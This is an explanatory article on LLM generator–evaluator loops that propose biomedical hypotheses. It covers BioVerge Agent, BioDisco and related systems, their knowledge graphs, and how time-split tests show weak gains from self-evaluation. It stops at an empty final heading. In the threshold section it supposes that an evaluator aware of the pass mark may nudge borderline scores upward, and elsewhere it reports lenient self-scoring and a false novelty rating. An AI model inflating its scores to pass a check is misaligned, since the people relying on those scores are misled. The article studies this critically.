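# LLM generator–evaluator loops for biomedical hypothesis generation, and how their novelty and plausibility checks fail

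## What do these systems do, and where did the idea come from?

Automated hypothesis generation in biomedicine uses software to propose previously unreported relations between drugs, genes, diseases and other entities. Many recent systems divide the work between two modules, a generator and an evaluator, built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict, and so to write, language. The generator proposes a hypothesis. The evaluator assesses whether it is new and reasonable, then returns a score and comments that the generator uses to revise it. Such systems often check hypotheses against a literature-derived knowledge graph, a database of statements that software has extracted from published papers.

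One example comes from Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioVerge*: heavy metals may cause diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina in people with diabetes) by setting off oxidative stress and inflammation, which wear down the blood vessels of the eye. As a triple, the same hypothesis is

(heavy metals, cause, diabetic retinopathy).

A triple has the form (*s*, *r*, *o*), where the subject *s* and the object *o* are biomedical entities and *r* is a relation from a fixed list. The triple leaves out the mechanism described in the sentence, but a program can look the triple up in a database. Authors can word the claim about heavy metals in many ways. Once software has converted the claims of millions of papers into triples, a single query shows whether the database contains this one.

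### Swanson and the two literatures

Searching the literature for hypotheses long predates language models. In 1986, Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, began publishing medical hypotheses he had found by reading papers. He coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for what he was looking for. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes it as knowledge that is published but effectively buried, because researchers in one field do not know the work of another. If one set of papers links A to B, and a separate set links B to C, then A and C may be linked, even though no paper mentions both.

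Swanson's first case linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up. Nobody had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's before. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, the literature on Raynaud's (C) contained a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and red cells that deformed less easily than normal. Swanson searched the literature on these blood factors (B) for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil (A) lowers viscosity and makes red cells more deformable. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds another link, the clumping of platelets, which is high in Raynaud's patients and which a fatty acid in fish oil reduces.

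The A–B and B–C links suggest A–C but don't prove it. Viscous blood might be a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause, so that thinning it wouldn't help, or fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter. The two literatures together give a reason to run a trial, and researchers at Albany Medical College ran one. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that they randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil capsules and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

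In a 1989 letter to an information science journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson took an early report of the trial as support for his method. That is fair, but the support is modest because the benefit appeared in a subgroup of about twenty people and the main p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05.

As Bekhuis described it, the method for migraine was to search an index of medical articles for titles on migraine and for titles on magnesium, list the terms the two sets shared, and have an expert review the list. The shared terms suggested several ways a lack of magnesium might trigger attacks. Two later reviews, *Role of magnesium in the pathogenesis and treatment of migraine* (2009) and *Magnesium in headache* (2011), describe such mechanisms. Magnesium deficiency promotes cortical spreading depression (a slow wave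 of disturbed electrical activity across the surface of the brain) and makes platelets clump.

The reasoning that linked fish oil to Raynaud's and magnesium to migraine also produces many other candidates, because most drugs share some intermediate term with most diseases. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything indirectly linked to each disease by the number of shared links. Fish oil came 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. A statistical measure of association put them lower, at 1,512th and 458th, so a reader given either kind of list would still have to do nearly all the work of finding the promising candidates.

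Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser knew about this problem. Their program Arrowsmith, which partly automated the method, ignored several thousand common words on a hand-made list, dropped terms based on their frequency, and let the user restrict the search to a category such as "dietary factor". Later programs read abstracts instead of titles and mapped words to standard concepts, so that synonyms counted as one. Their developers usually tested them by checking whether they rediscovered the fish oil and magnesium links. Bekhuis saw the weakness of this test and suggested a broader one, in which a program mines the literature only up to a cutoff date and is then checked for whether it recovers relations that researchers established later. Time-split tests of today's systems work the same way.

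### From abstracts to a knowledge graph

A program that counts how often two terms appear together records that they are related but not how. A knowledge graph also records how they are related. Its nodes are entities and its labelled edges are relations, so each triple is one edge and Swanson's A–B–C chain is a path of two edges.

BioVerge takes its triples from PubTator3, a free service of the US National Library of Medicine described in *PubTator 3.0* (Wei, Allot and colleagues, 2024). Each week the software collects new articles and marks the names of genes and proteins, chemicals, diseases, genetic variants, species and cell lines. It replaces each name with a database identifier, so that "PON1" and "paraoxonase 1" become the same node. A model called BioREx then reads the abstract and assigns relations to pairs of entities, choosing from twelve types. For example, "treat" joins a chemical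 to a disease, "negative correlate" means that more of one entity goes with less of the other, and "associate" covers complex or unclear relations. At the time of the paper, PubTator3 had 33 million relations between 8.8 million distinct pairs. It also holds about six million full-text articles, but it extracts relations only from abstracts because processing the full texts would take too much computing.

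The extraction is good but imperfect, with an F-score of 82.0% on hand-annotated abstracts. This score combines the share of extracted relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that the software finds. The annotations come from *BioRED* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 600 abstracts for training and testing such software. They are themselves open to dispute, since agreement between annotators on relations was 77.91%. Plain associations make up 52% of the relations in the collection. The annotators also had to split complex statements into pairs. From a sentence saying that bortezomib and dexamethasone together treat multiple myeloma, they made one pair for the two drugs and one for each drug with the disease. Anyone who sees only a drug–disease pair will not know that the evidence concerned a combination.

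The graph leaves out much else in an abstract. The fish-oil trial would become (fish oil, treat, Raynaud disease). That triple would omit the daily dose (3.96 grams of one fatty acid and 2.64 of another), the comparison with olive oil, the number of patients and the restriction to primary Raynaud's. A single case report and a trial with thousands of patients would yield the same edge. To recover these details, an agent has to follow the edge back to its article and read the abstract, which it can do only if its designers built in that step.

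Information about species is also lost, though less obviously. PubTator3 recognises the names of species and cell lines but doesn't extract relations that involve either. A gene's identifier may still show whether the gene is from a mouse or a human. An edge between a drug and a disease doesn't indicate the species, so a result in mice looks like a result in patients.

Missing a negation can do the most damage, because it reverses the meaning. Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and Rindflesch (2017), in *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations extracted from biomedical research literature*, studied SemRep, an older program that also extracts triples. From a sentence saying that the blood-pressure drug losartan does *not* produce cough, SemRep extracted "Losartan-CAUSES-Coughing". To address this, they labeled each triple on a scale from fact to "counterfact", with separate labels for claims that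 are conditional or that the author leaves open. PubTator3 uses different software and may not make this mistake, but none of its twelve relation types means "has no effect on", so a negative finding can enter the graph only as a positive relation or not at all.

Newer work tries to keep some of this information. The pipeline in *Data Overdose?* (2025) adds a context field to each triple, making it a "quadruple", but was tried on only 44 abstracts. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) uses a graph in which every edge carries the clinical conditions under which the relation applies, and several edges with different conditions can join the same two nodes. Such a graph could record that fish oil helps in primary Raynaud's without implying that it helps in the secondary form.

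### Language models and the first critics

Language models made it possible to add a step to this older method, in which the program reads the papers behind a link. Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025) note in *SKiM-GPT* that co-occurrence search finds statistical associations rather than biological relationships, produces false leads, and does not assess whether the papers agree with a given hypothesis. Their program finds A–B–C links by co-occurrence, then gives the abstracts to an OpenAI model, which scores the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported) and explains the score. On 14 hypotheses about drugs, genes and diseases, its scores agreed closely with those of four biologists (a weighted kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, the sample was small, all four biologists were co-authors of the paper, and two of them had chosen the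 cases.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. An LLM agent is a language model run by a program that lets it call tools, such as a database search, and use the results to choose its next step. The evaluator in a hypothesis system is always a judge and often also an agent, since it may query the graph before giving a score.

Access to a database matters because language models invent things. Wei and colleagues asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 eight questions, including which drugs can treat breast cancer, and requested citations. Of the 36 articles it cited from memory, two supported the claim they were cited for. When it could query PubTator3, 279 of 292 did. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so we can infer little about current ones from the first figure, but it helps to explain why designers wanted to tie the generator to a graph.

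The second agent comes from a different source, an analogy with how scientists work. *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early biomedical example with four roles. An Analyst picks keywords out of a research background, an Engineer searches PubMed with them, and a Scientist combines the results with the background into a hypothesis. A Critic then examines the hypothesis for robustness, coherence and novelty before it is final. The Critic's comments are used either to refine the hypothesis or to prompt the Analyst for more material. Qi and colleagues compare this to the discussion and refutation through which researchers develop hypotheses.

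They tested the system on research backgrounds from papers published in August 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4, which was outside the loop, scored each hypothesis from 0 to 3 on novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability, but not on correctness. Giving a single agent search tools helped very little, while dividing the work among several agents raised the scores markedly. The test compared single agents with the whole team, so the gain cannot be credited to the Critic in particular. For the individual models, GPT-4's scores correlated above 0.7 with those of three biomedical experts, which is some evidence that GPT-4 judged hypotheses much as experts do.

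The Critic in Qi and colleagues' 2024 system could use PubMed searches but not a knowledge graph, which they suggested adding as a next step. Later systems such as BioVerge and BioDisco added knowledge graphs.

### New, plausible, true

Evaluators of this kind judge whether a hypothesis is novel and plausible, but their approval doesn't establish that it is true. A hypothesis can have any one of these properties without the others. It is novel if nobody has published it by a given date. Its plausibility is a judgment, made before any test, of how well it fits what is already known. Its truth depends on what happens in cells and patients, which only observation or experiment can establish.

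A hypothesis can be new but implausible. Freeman and colleagues included several false leads in their 14 cases, one of which linked diabetes to stavudine, an HIV drug, through the gene AHR. In many abstracts, "AHR" stands for "adjusted hazard ratio", a statistical measure, rather than the gene, and the link probably arose from this confusion. The idea that stavudine treats diabetes through AHR may well be new, since nobody had a reason to propose it.

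A hypothesis can be plausible and false. For example, the blood-pressure drug losartan does not cause a cough, but ACE inhibitors, another class of blood-pressure drugs, are well known for causing one. Losartan acts on the same hormone system, so a pharmacologist might reasonably have expected it to cause a cough too, and someone could write a fluent paragraph arguing that it does.

"Tamoxifen treats breast cancer" is true but already known, so it is worthless as a discovery. Whether a hypothesis is new depends on the date. The idea that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's was new in 1986 and is not new today, though the effect of fish oil on blood vessels has not changed.

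A system that consults only texts and a graph can estimate how novel and plausible a hypothesis is, but someone has to test it in the laboratory or the clinic to find out whether it is true. In *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing*, Hasib, Jo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 87 papers on AI systems for research, published between 2018 and July 2025 and drawn from several sciences. Many of the systems generated hypotheses or ideas, but fewer went on to test them.

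## How does a generator–evaluator loop run, step by step?

BioVerge Agent, which Yang and colleagues built to work with their BioVerge database, is a good first example because its queries are narrow. Each query names two entities, such as heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy, and the system has to supply the relation between them and a short description of how that relation might work. It chooses the relation from eleven of PubTator3's twelve types. Yang and colleagues excluded the vague "associate", which would have been an easy answer for many pairs.

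The database holds about 10.6 million triples and 8.9 million articles, all from before January 2024. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini acted as both generator and evaluator. Yang and colleagues chose it partly because it was cheap and partly because they worried that a newer model might already have seen the 2024 findings they planned to use as a test. They ran no other models, and gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a current model might need quite different numbers of searches and rounds from those given below.

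### From query to answer

A run has eight steps:

1. A user enters the two entities.
2. The generator searches the database. It can list the relations already recorded between the entities, find the shortest path between them in the graph, look up broader or narrower terms for a disease or chemical, and read the abstracts of matching articles.
3. The generator proposes a relation and writes the description.
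4. The evaluator receives the proposal and searches the same database with the same functions.
5. The evaluator returns a flag that marks the proposal as new or not new, written feedback, and a score from 0 to 100.
6. If the proposal is new and its score reaches a preset acceptance threshold, the loop stops and returns it.
7. Otherwise the generator reads the feedback and revises the proposal or makes a different one, and the loop goes back to step 4. The generator may also keep the relation and rewrite only the description.
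8. If no proposal has passed when the rounds run out, a separate call to a language model picks an answer from the record of the run.

The searches in steps 2 and 4 are also loops. Both modules use ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. In each cycle, the model writes a "thought", a short note on its findings so far and what to do next. It then writes one action, which is either a call to a search function or a finished answer. If the action is a call, the program around the model runs it and adds the result, called an observation, to a memory log. The model reads this log before its next thought. Each module can run at most ten cycles per round.

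The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists ReAct among the standard tools for building AI research agents. According to the survey, self-critique, search and memory help an agent explore but do not guarantee that anyone has independently checked its claims.

Yang and colleagues' published record of the heavy-metals run shows that a proposal can be accepted after very little checking. The generator's first thought already contained the mechanism, oxidative stress and inflammation, before it had looked anything up. It then made one call, for any recorded relation between heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy, which returned nothing, and on that basis it proposed "cause" as the relation.

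The evaluator searched for the same triple, then for articles about both entities, and found nothing. When it dropped retinopathy from the search, it got five articles. Judging by their titles, they were about cancer, kidney damage, a roundworm, an alga and herbal antioxidants. The evaluator wrote that none of them linked heavy metals directly to diabetic retinopathy, but it accepted the mechanism as plausible, marked the hypothesis as new and gave it a score of 75. The articles supported a link between heavy metals and oxidative stress, but the rest of the argument, from oxidative stress to damage in the diabetic eye, came from the model's training.

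### What the evaluator returns

The "Is New" flag is true if the proposed triple is absent from the database. The feedback is a paragraph on whether the hypothesis is reasonable and how the generator could improve it. The score, this system's plausibility score, is a number for how reasonable the hypothesis seems "based on your feedback", so the model writes its reasons before giving the number. Yang and colleagues did not define any points on the scale, so the difference between a 60 and a 75 is left to the model.

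They told the evaluator to search for counter-evidence, but they defined its feedback as a justification of the hypothesis's plausibility and novelty, along with suggestions. In the heavy-metals run, the evaluator searched for studies that might strengthen the hypothesis but not for evidence against it.

The acceptance threshold turns the score into a decision. If *n* is the flag and *s* the score in a given round, and τ is the threshold, the loop stops in the first round where

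*n* = true and *s* ≥ τ.

Yang and colleagues tried thresholds of 30, 50, 70 and 90. The heavy-metals hypothesis, which scored 75, would pass at the first three and go back for revision at 90. In the paper's main text, the score is the only condition for stopping, but the instructions to the two modules also require the hypothesis to be new. A high-scoring hypothesis that the evaluator had marked as already known would therefore pass under the main text's rule but not under the instructions.

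Yang and colleagues also wrote the threshold into the instructions for both modules, so the evaluator's prompt includes the score that will end the run. The evaluator might therefore nudge a borderline hypothesis over the threshold, as a human examiner who knows the pass mark may do with a borderline candidate. They did not test this, but could easily do so by hiding the threshold from the evaluator.

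The program runs for at most three rounds. If no proposal has passed by then, it sends the whole memory log to a language model, which extracts the proposal it rates most reasonable and confident. That proposal doesn't have to meet the threshold or the novelty condition. The system therefore answers every query, even when the evaluator rejected every proposal, and someone who sees only the answer can't tell whether it passed.

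### One agent or two

Yang and colleagues built two versions of the system. In the single-agent version, the generator and evaluator share one memory log, so the evaluator can read the generator's searches and reasoning. In the double-agent version, each module has its own log, and the evaluator sees the proposal but not how the generator arrived at it.

Yang and colleagues tried both a shared log and separate logs. A shared log saves money because the evaluator doesn't have to repeat searches, and it lets the evaluator aim its feedback at a particular step in the reasoning. Separate logs let the two modules explore independently, which Yang and colleagues expected would make the reasoning more varied and reduce the risk of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented things as fact.

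The single agent made between two and four database calls per query, mostly direct look-ups of relations and triples, while the double agent made between 8.4 and 13.3 on average, and more of them were for articles. But the double agent's evaluator often gave feedback too general to act on, such as "insufficient evidence". Yang and colleagues attributed this to the evaluator not having seen the generator's reasoning. They suspected that overconfidence led the single agent to give lenient scores.

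The number of rounds fits that suspicion. The single agent averaged between 1.05 and 1.26 rounds per query, depending on the threshold. Since every run has at least one round, an average of 1.26 means that at most 26% of queries had a second. So in the single-agent version, the evaluator accepted most proposals in the first round, and feedback and revision seldom happened.

Yang and colleagues report that the double agent's average number of rounds rose with the threshold, from 4.18 to 7.87. These figures are hard to reconcile with a maximum of three rounds. Even if the generator's and evaluator's turns were counted separately, the total could not exceed six. The double agent probably did run longer than the single agent, and longer still at higher thresholds, but the exact numbers are not safe to rely on. Even with the extra rounds, its proposals matched later findings less often than the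 single agent's in their tests.

### BioDisco's larger team

In *BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025), the user enters a topic instead of two entities, and the system writes hypotheses as sentences that can involve any number of genes, drugs and diseases. All of its agents normally run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Before the loop starts, a Background agent searches PubMed and summarises the results in fewer than 150 words. An Explorer agent queries PrimeKG, a knowledge graph from 2022 that combines existing biomedical databases. The program matches the user's keywords to nodes with similar meanings, and a language model picks the five to ten that best fit the background. The program then retrieves the edges and longer paths around those nodes and converts them to text. The Scientist agent reads the summary and the graph extract and writes up to three hypotheses, each one sentence of at most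 30 words.

Each hypothesis then enters its own loop, in which three agents share the work of judging and revising:

- The Critic scores the hypothesis from 0 to 5 on each of four criteria, for a total of up to 20, and gives a one-sentence reason for each score. Novelty is whether the hypothesis introduces ideas "not present in the background". Relevance is how well it fits the background and the evidence, significance is how much it could advance biology or medicine, and verifiability is whether current methods could test it.
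- The Reviewer reads the scores and decides what to look up. A low novelty score leads to another search of the graph, a low verifiability score to a search of PubMed, and a low relevance score back to the background summary.
- The Refiner rewrites the hypothesis using the new material. Ke and colleagues told it to leave the hypothesis alone if it could find only changes of style to make.

The PrimeKG graph is good for finding chains of interacting molecules, but it contains nothing from after 2022. PubMed is up to date, and the system searches it again in each round. A language model writes the search query, and the program loosens the query if it returns too few articles.

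The loop runs for at most three cycles and can stop early if the total score passes a threshold. Until then, the Reviewer always finds something to improve. If every score is above 3, it is instructed to pick a criterion that scored 4, taking novelty first, then significance, relevance and verifiability. Generating one hypothesis takes two to three minutes and costs about seven cents, compared with less than half a cent when the same team of agents works without searches or revision.

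### The GPR153 example

Ke and colleagues show a complete run on the topic "Role of GPR153 in vascular injury and disease". GPR153 is a receptor, a protein through which a cell responds to signals. Biologists do not yet know which molecule activates it. According to the Background agent's summary, GPR153 affects the response to vascular injury through several signalling pathways, including cAMP and YAP/TAZ. The graph contained an edge between GPR153 and another protein, CEBPB.

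The Scientist used this material to propose that GPR153, when active in blood vessel muscle cells, increases the activity of inflammatory genes through YAP/TAZ. This would promote neointima formation, the growth of new tissue on the inside of an injured artery, which can narrow it. The Critic gave this first draft 17 out of 20. No individual score was below 4, so the Reviewer followed its order of priority and chose novelty, asking for more detail on the mechanism. After another search of the graph, the Refiner added CEBPB and two other proteins, and the total rose to 19. Two further revisions did not change the total.

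| Version | Proposed link between GPR153 and neointima | Novelty | Relevance | Significance | Verifiability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | YAP/TAZ | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| First revision | CEBPB and YAP1, possibly with EGR1 and GSK3B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Second revision | A CEBPB network with YAP1, EGR1 and GSK3B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Final version | A CEBPB network with NRF1, CD7, YAP1 and GSK3B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |

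During the run, the system's own PubMed search found a study that had already reported nearly all of the first draft, *Orphan receptor GPR153 facilitates vascular damage responses* (Shao, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). Shao and colleagues tied off a carotid artery in mice whose blood-vessel muscle cells lacked a working GPR153 gene. After 28 days these mice had less neointima than normal mice, and the muscle layer of their arteries had shown weaker activation of inflammatory genes. In human muscle cells, reducing GPR153 lowered the levels of YAP and TAZ. Shao and colleagues traced these effects to cAMP, a messenger molecule inside the cell, which the Scientist's draft left out.

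The Critic gave the draft 4 out of 5 for novelty, even though it had the retrieved literature. This is in effect a false "new" verdict, where a novelty check passes an idea that someone has already published. The score is too high even by the Critic's own definition of novelty, because the background summary had already connected GPR153 with vascular injury and YAP/TAZ.

The later versions add a list of proteins, most of which came from the graph. An edge between two proteins in PrimeKG is evidence that they interact, but much weaker evidence that they form a signalling chain in the wall of an injured artery, as the final version proposes. One of the experts Ke and colleagues consulted thought the idea was testable and outlined suitable experiments, but nobody has reported running them.

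The last revision also added to the complexity it was meant to reduce. By then verifiability was the only criterion without full marks, because the Critic thought such a complex set of connections would be hard to test. The Refiner responded by adding two more proteins, NRF1 and CD7. The verifiability score stayed at 4, again because of the complexity.

### Where other systems differ

Most of these systems use the same language model for the generator and the evaluator. This is the simplest choice, but the evaluator then has the same knowledge gaps as the generator and can fill them only by looking things up. Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, is much larger than BioVerge Agent or BioDisco, but all of its agents also ran on one family of models, Gemini 2.0.

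Systems also differ in how much of the earlier conversation each agent reads. Nasser, Pesantez Borja and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system that looks for features in microscope images of bladder tumours that could predict patients' outcomes. They compared a version in which every agent reads the whole conversation with one in which each agent receives only the relevant output of the agent before it. The second version used 57.5% less input text and took about as long, but scored 7 out of 10 for novelty instead of 8.

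Separate memories made BioVerge do more work because its evaluator received only the proposal and had to search again from the beginning, whereas Nasser and colleagues passed on the material the next agent needed. *RareAgent* (2025), which looks for new uses of existing drugs in rare diseases, tries to get independent criticism from agents that share a memory. One agent builds the case for a hypothesis and another challenges it, and both work on the same "whiteboard" of evidence.

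SAGE proposes hypotheses using a graph that its developers extracted from 1,650 sources, nearly all of them papers on bladder cancer or the computer analysis of tissue images. To decide whether a hypothesis is new, the system searches the literature online instead of using the graph. A critic scores each hypothesis from 1 to 10 and sends it back for revision if the score is too low.

SAGE can also use three agents to assess novelty. A Prover argues that the hypothesis is new, a Verifier looks for earlier work that refutes this, and a Judge weighs the two sides. All three can search six literature databases. If the standard deviation of their scores is above 1.0, they debate for up to three rounds. The final score is the unweighted average of the three, so the Prover's score counts as much as the Judge's.

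*Simulate Scientific Reasoning with Multiple Large Language Models*, posted by Xu, Liu and colleagues in December 2024, describes Coated-LLM, a system that predicts whether a pair of drugs will work in an animal model of Alzheimer's disease. It does not check novelty. Its evidence is text from a database of the biological pathways that each drug affects. A Researcher agent makes the prediction five times and keeps the majority answer, Reviewers criticise the reasoning, and a Moderator combines the Researcher's answer and the criticism into a final answer. There is only one pass of review, so the Reviewers never see a revised version.

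Because each prediction was either right or wrong, Xu and colleagues could measure what the review contributed. With GPT-4, adding the Reviewers and Moderator raised accuracy by 5% and precision (the share of positive predictions that were correct) by 9%, but the system missed more of the combinations that did work. A gain in accuracy is better evidence that a critic helps than a rise in the critic's own scores, though almost half of the drug pairs in the data were untested and the researchers had assumed they would not work. *Multi Agent Large Language Models for Biomedical Hypothesis Generation* (Xu, Soto, Shahnawaz and colleagues, 2025) later reported a promising laboratory result for one predicted combination.

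A loop that stops at a threshold needs absolute scores, because comparing two hypotheses shows which is better but not whether either is good enough. However, absolute scores tend to bunch together. Ke and colleagues compared BioDisco with four simpler versions of itself, using a language model outside the loop to score the hypotheses from 0 to 3. The five versions averaged between 2.27 and 2.66, and nearly every hypothesis scored 3 for relevance.

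They therefore had the judge compare hypotheses in pairs, which separated the versions more clearly on novelty and significance. They analysed the results with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning wins and losses into a ranking:

log odds(*i* beats *j*) = α + β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*

Here β is the strength of each version, and α is the advantage of being read first. An unbiased judge would have an α of zero. For novelty, Ke and colleagues estimated α at 0.80, with a standard error of 0.36. At that value, the judge would pick the first of two equally strong versions about 69% of the time. Pairwise judging therefore has its own bias, which developers can largely cancel by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

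According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system's agents generate, debate and rework hypotheses in a tournament, and the results guide the next round of proposals. Ke and colleagues note that Co-Scientist ranks the hypotheses with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. These ratings only compare hypotheses with one another, so the best of a poor set can still rank first.

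| System | Model for generator and evaluator | Memory | Evidence | Scoring in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioVerge Agent | Same (gpt-4o-mini) | Shared or separate, depending on the version | Graph and abstracts | Absolute, 0 to 100 |
| BioDisco | Same (GPT-4.1) | Separate, with selected material passed on | PrimeKG and live PubMed search | Absolute, 0 to 20 |
| SAGE | Assigned role by role | Both tried | Graph for proposals, online literature for novelty | Absolute, 1 to 10, with debate |
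| Coated-LLM | Same (GPT-4) | Reviewers read the Researcher's reasoning | Pathway data as text | No score; majority vote on whether the drugs will work |
| Co-Scientist | Same (Gemini 2.0) | Tournament results feed back into new proposals | Web search and specialised models | Pairwise, in a tournament |

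## How often do the loops anticipate findings published later?

Laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often judge hypothesis systems with a time-split test. They give a system only knowledge from before a cutoff date and compare its proposals with findings published later. In the main test of this kind, from 2025, the best version of BioVerge Agent named the published relation for 38% of the entity pairs. The same language model scored 37% without a database or an evaluator.

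### How a time-split test works

The researchers choose a cutoff date and build a knowledge base from facts published before it. They then collect facts that first appeared after the cutoff and are absent from the knowledge base. In BioVerge, each of these facts is a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*). The researchers hide the relation *r*, and the system sees the two entities and proposes a relation of its own, *r̂*. The match rate is

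match rate = (number of test triples for which *r̂* = *r*) ÷ (number of test triples).

The knowledge base, any literature the system can search and the model's training text must all end at the cutoff. If any of them includes later material, the system may look up or remember the answer, which is called leakage. Training data is the hardest of the three to control, because nobody can remove a year of data from a trained model. Asking the model to ignore that year does not work either. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models used later knowledge despite such instructions.

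*From Task Executors to Research Partners* (2025), a review of tests for biomedical AI, describes a variant of the method called Dyport, a 2024 benchmark that applies cutoff dates to a changing knowledge graph and gives more weight to important findings.

For BioVerge, Yang and colleagues set the cutoff at 1 January 2024. The knowledge base contains 10.6 million triples linking 558,006 entities. For the test set, they took triples from 2024 that involve diabetes, removed any already in the knowledge base, and kept those from the 50 highest-ranked journals. This left 177 triples from 135 papers.

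The test answers and the knowledge base both come from PubTator3, so some of the "correct" answers are probably extraction errors. Yang and colleagues do not describe checking the answers by hand.

### BioVerge's match rates

Yang and colleagues compared their agent with three simpler methods, none of which has an evaluator. In plain prompting, the model reasons step by step with no outside information. The second method adds related triples to the prompt, and the third adds related articles. The agent and all three simpler methods used gpt-4o-mini, so the results below are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

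| Version | Acceptance threshold | Match rate | Matches out of 177 | Proposals absent from the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | none | 36.72% | 65 | 94.35% |
| Related triples in the prompt | none | 32.20% | 57 | 97.18% |
| Related articles in the prompt | none | 43.37% | about 77 | 93.22% |
| Single agent | 30 | 32.76% | 58 | 99.43% |
| Single agent | 50 | 38.42% | 68 | 100% |
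| Single agent | 70 | 33.89% | 60 | 100% |
| Single agent | 90 | 31.07% | 55 | 100% |
| Double agent | 30 | 25.98% | 46 | 98.31% |
| Double agent | 50 | 25.98% | 46 | 100% |
| Double agent | 70 | 22.60% | 40 | 98.31% |
| Double agent | 90 | 17.51% | 31 | 99.44% |
| Generator without evaluator | none | 33.89% | 60 | 100% |

The paper gives only percentages. The counts can be calculated from them, except for 43.37%, which does not correspond to a whole number out of 177. It would fit 72 matches out of 166, so perhaps some queries failed in that run.

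The method that only put articles into the prompt had the highest match rate. Yang and colleagues praise this method for its descriptions but do not comment on its match rate. The method's five-point lead over the best single agent could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that retrieval alone is better. Still, the agent's searches, evaluation and revision gave it no visible advantage over this much simpler method.

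Yang and colleagues also ran the single agent with access to articles only, and its match rate was 28.25%. The same model did 15 points better when it received articles in the prompt than when it had to search for them itself, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. The agent may have searched badly or stopped too early. The instructions may also have differed. Yang and colleagues published the agent's prompts, which forbid the answer "associate", but not those of the simpler methods. If the simpler methods were allowed to answer "associate", they had an extra way to score a match.

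The double agent did worse than plain prompting at every threshold, despite its many extra searches.

### Did a stricter threshold help?

Raising the plausibility threshold from 50 to 90 lowered the share of proposals that matched later findings, from 38.42% to 31.07% for the single agent and from 25.98% to 17.51% for the double agent. If proposals with higher plausibility scores were more likely to be true, the match rate should have risen.

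The single agent's drop in match rate from a threshold of 50 to 90 could easily be noise. It amounts to 13 matches, and the rate was also low at 30, so there is no steady trend. The double agent's results are more consistent. Its match rate never rose as the threshold went up, and a rough test for trend across the four thresholds gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is weak evidence that stricter evaluation made the proposals worse, with no sign that it improved them.

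A possible explanation is that a strict evaluator returns correct proposals for revision along with incorrect ones, and the generator may then replace a correct relation with a wrong one. Yang and colleagues could check this by counting how often a revision turned a match into a miss.

They also had a language model rate each description from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the articles that reported the finding. The average rating was similar for all versions, between 53 and 58, with a standard deviation of about 33 within each version. The double agent at a threshold of 90, which had the lowest match rate, averaged 56.36, while the best single agent averaged 54.10. A description can apparently resemble the right articles even when the relation is wrong, probably because any text about the same two entities shares much of its content with those articles.

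### Does self-evaluation help?

Yang and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation "notably enhances performance". Their evidence is a run in which they removed the evaluator and returned the generator's first proposal. The match rate fell from 38.42% (68 matches) to 33.89% (60 matches).

Eight matches are too few to support the claim. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −5 to +15 percentage points, so the evaluator could have helped a good deal, done nothing or done some harm. Both runs used the same 177 questions, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval, but it would need the answers to each question, and the paper reports only totals. Some papers also contributed several test triples, which are not fully independent, and accounting for that would widen the interval.

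The choice of threshold also favours the evaluator. Yang and colleagues made the comparison at 50, where the single agent did best. At 70, the agent with the evaluator had 60 matches, as many as the generator alone, and at 30 and 90 it had fewer. Averaged over the four thresholds, its match rate was 34.0%, almost the same as without an evaluator.

The evaluator also had little opportunity to change anything. At most 46 of the single agent's 177 queries (26%) went to a second round. The first proposal stood in all the others, so any real gain must have come from those 46 queries or fewer. The rest of the difference would be random variation between runs, which is expected because the model ran at a temperature of 0.7, where the same prompt can produce different answers.

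The same calculation isn't possible for the double agent, because its reported round counts exceed the stated maximum. Yang and colleagues did not run it without its evaluator either.

Yang and colleagues similarly infer that every source of information contributes, because the single agent's match rate fell to between 28.25% and 32.20% when they restricted it to one kind of source. But the agent with every source available scored only 31.07% at a threshold of 90, so changing the threshold affected the match rate about as much as removing most of the sources did.

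### What would guessing score?

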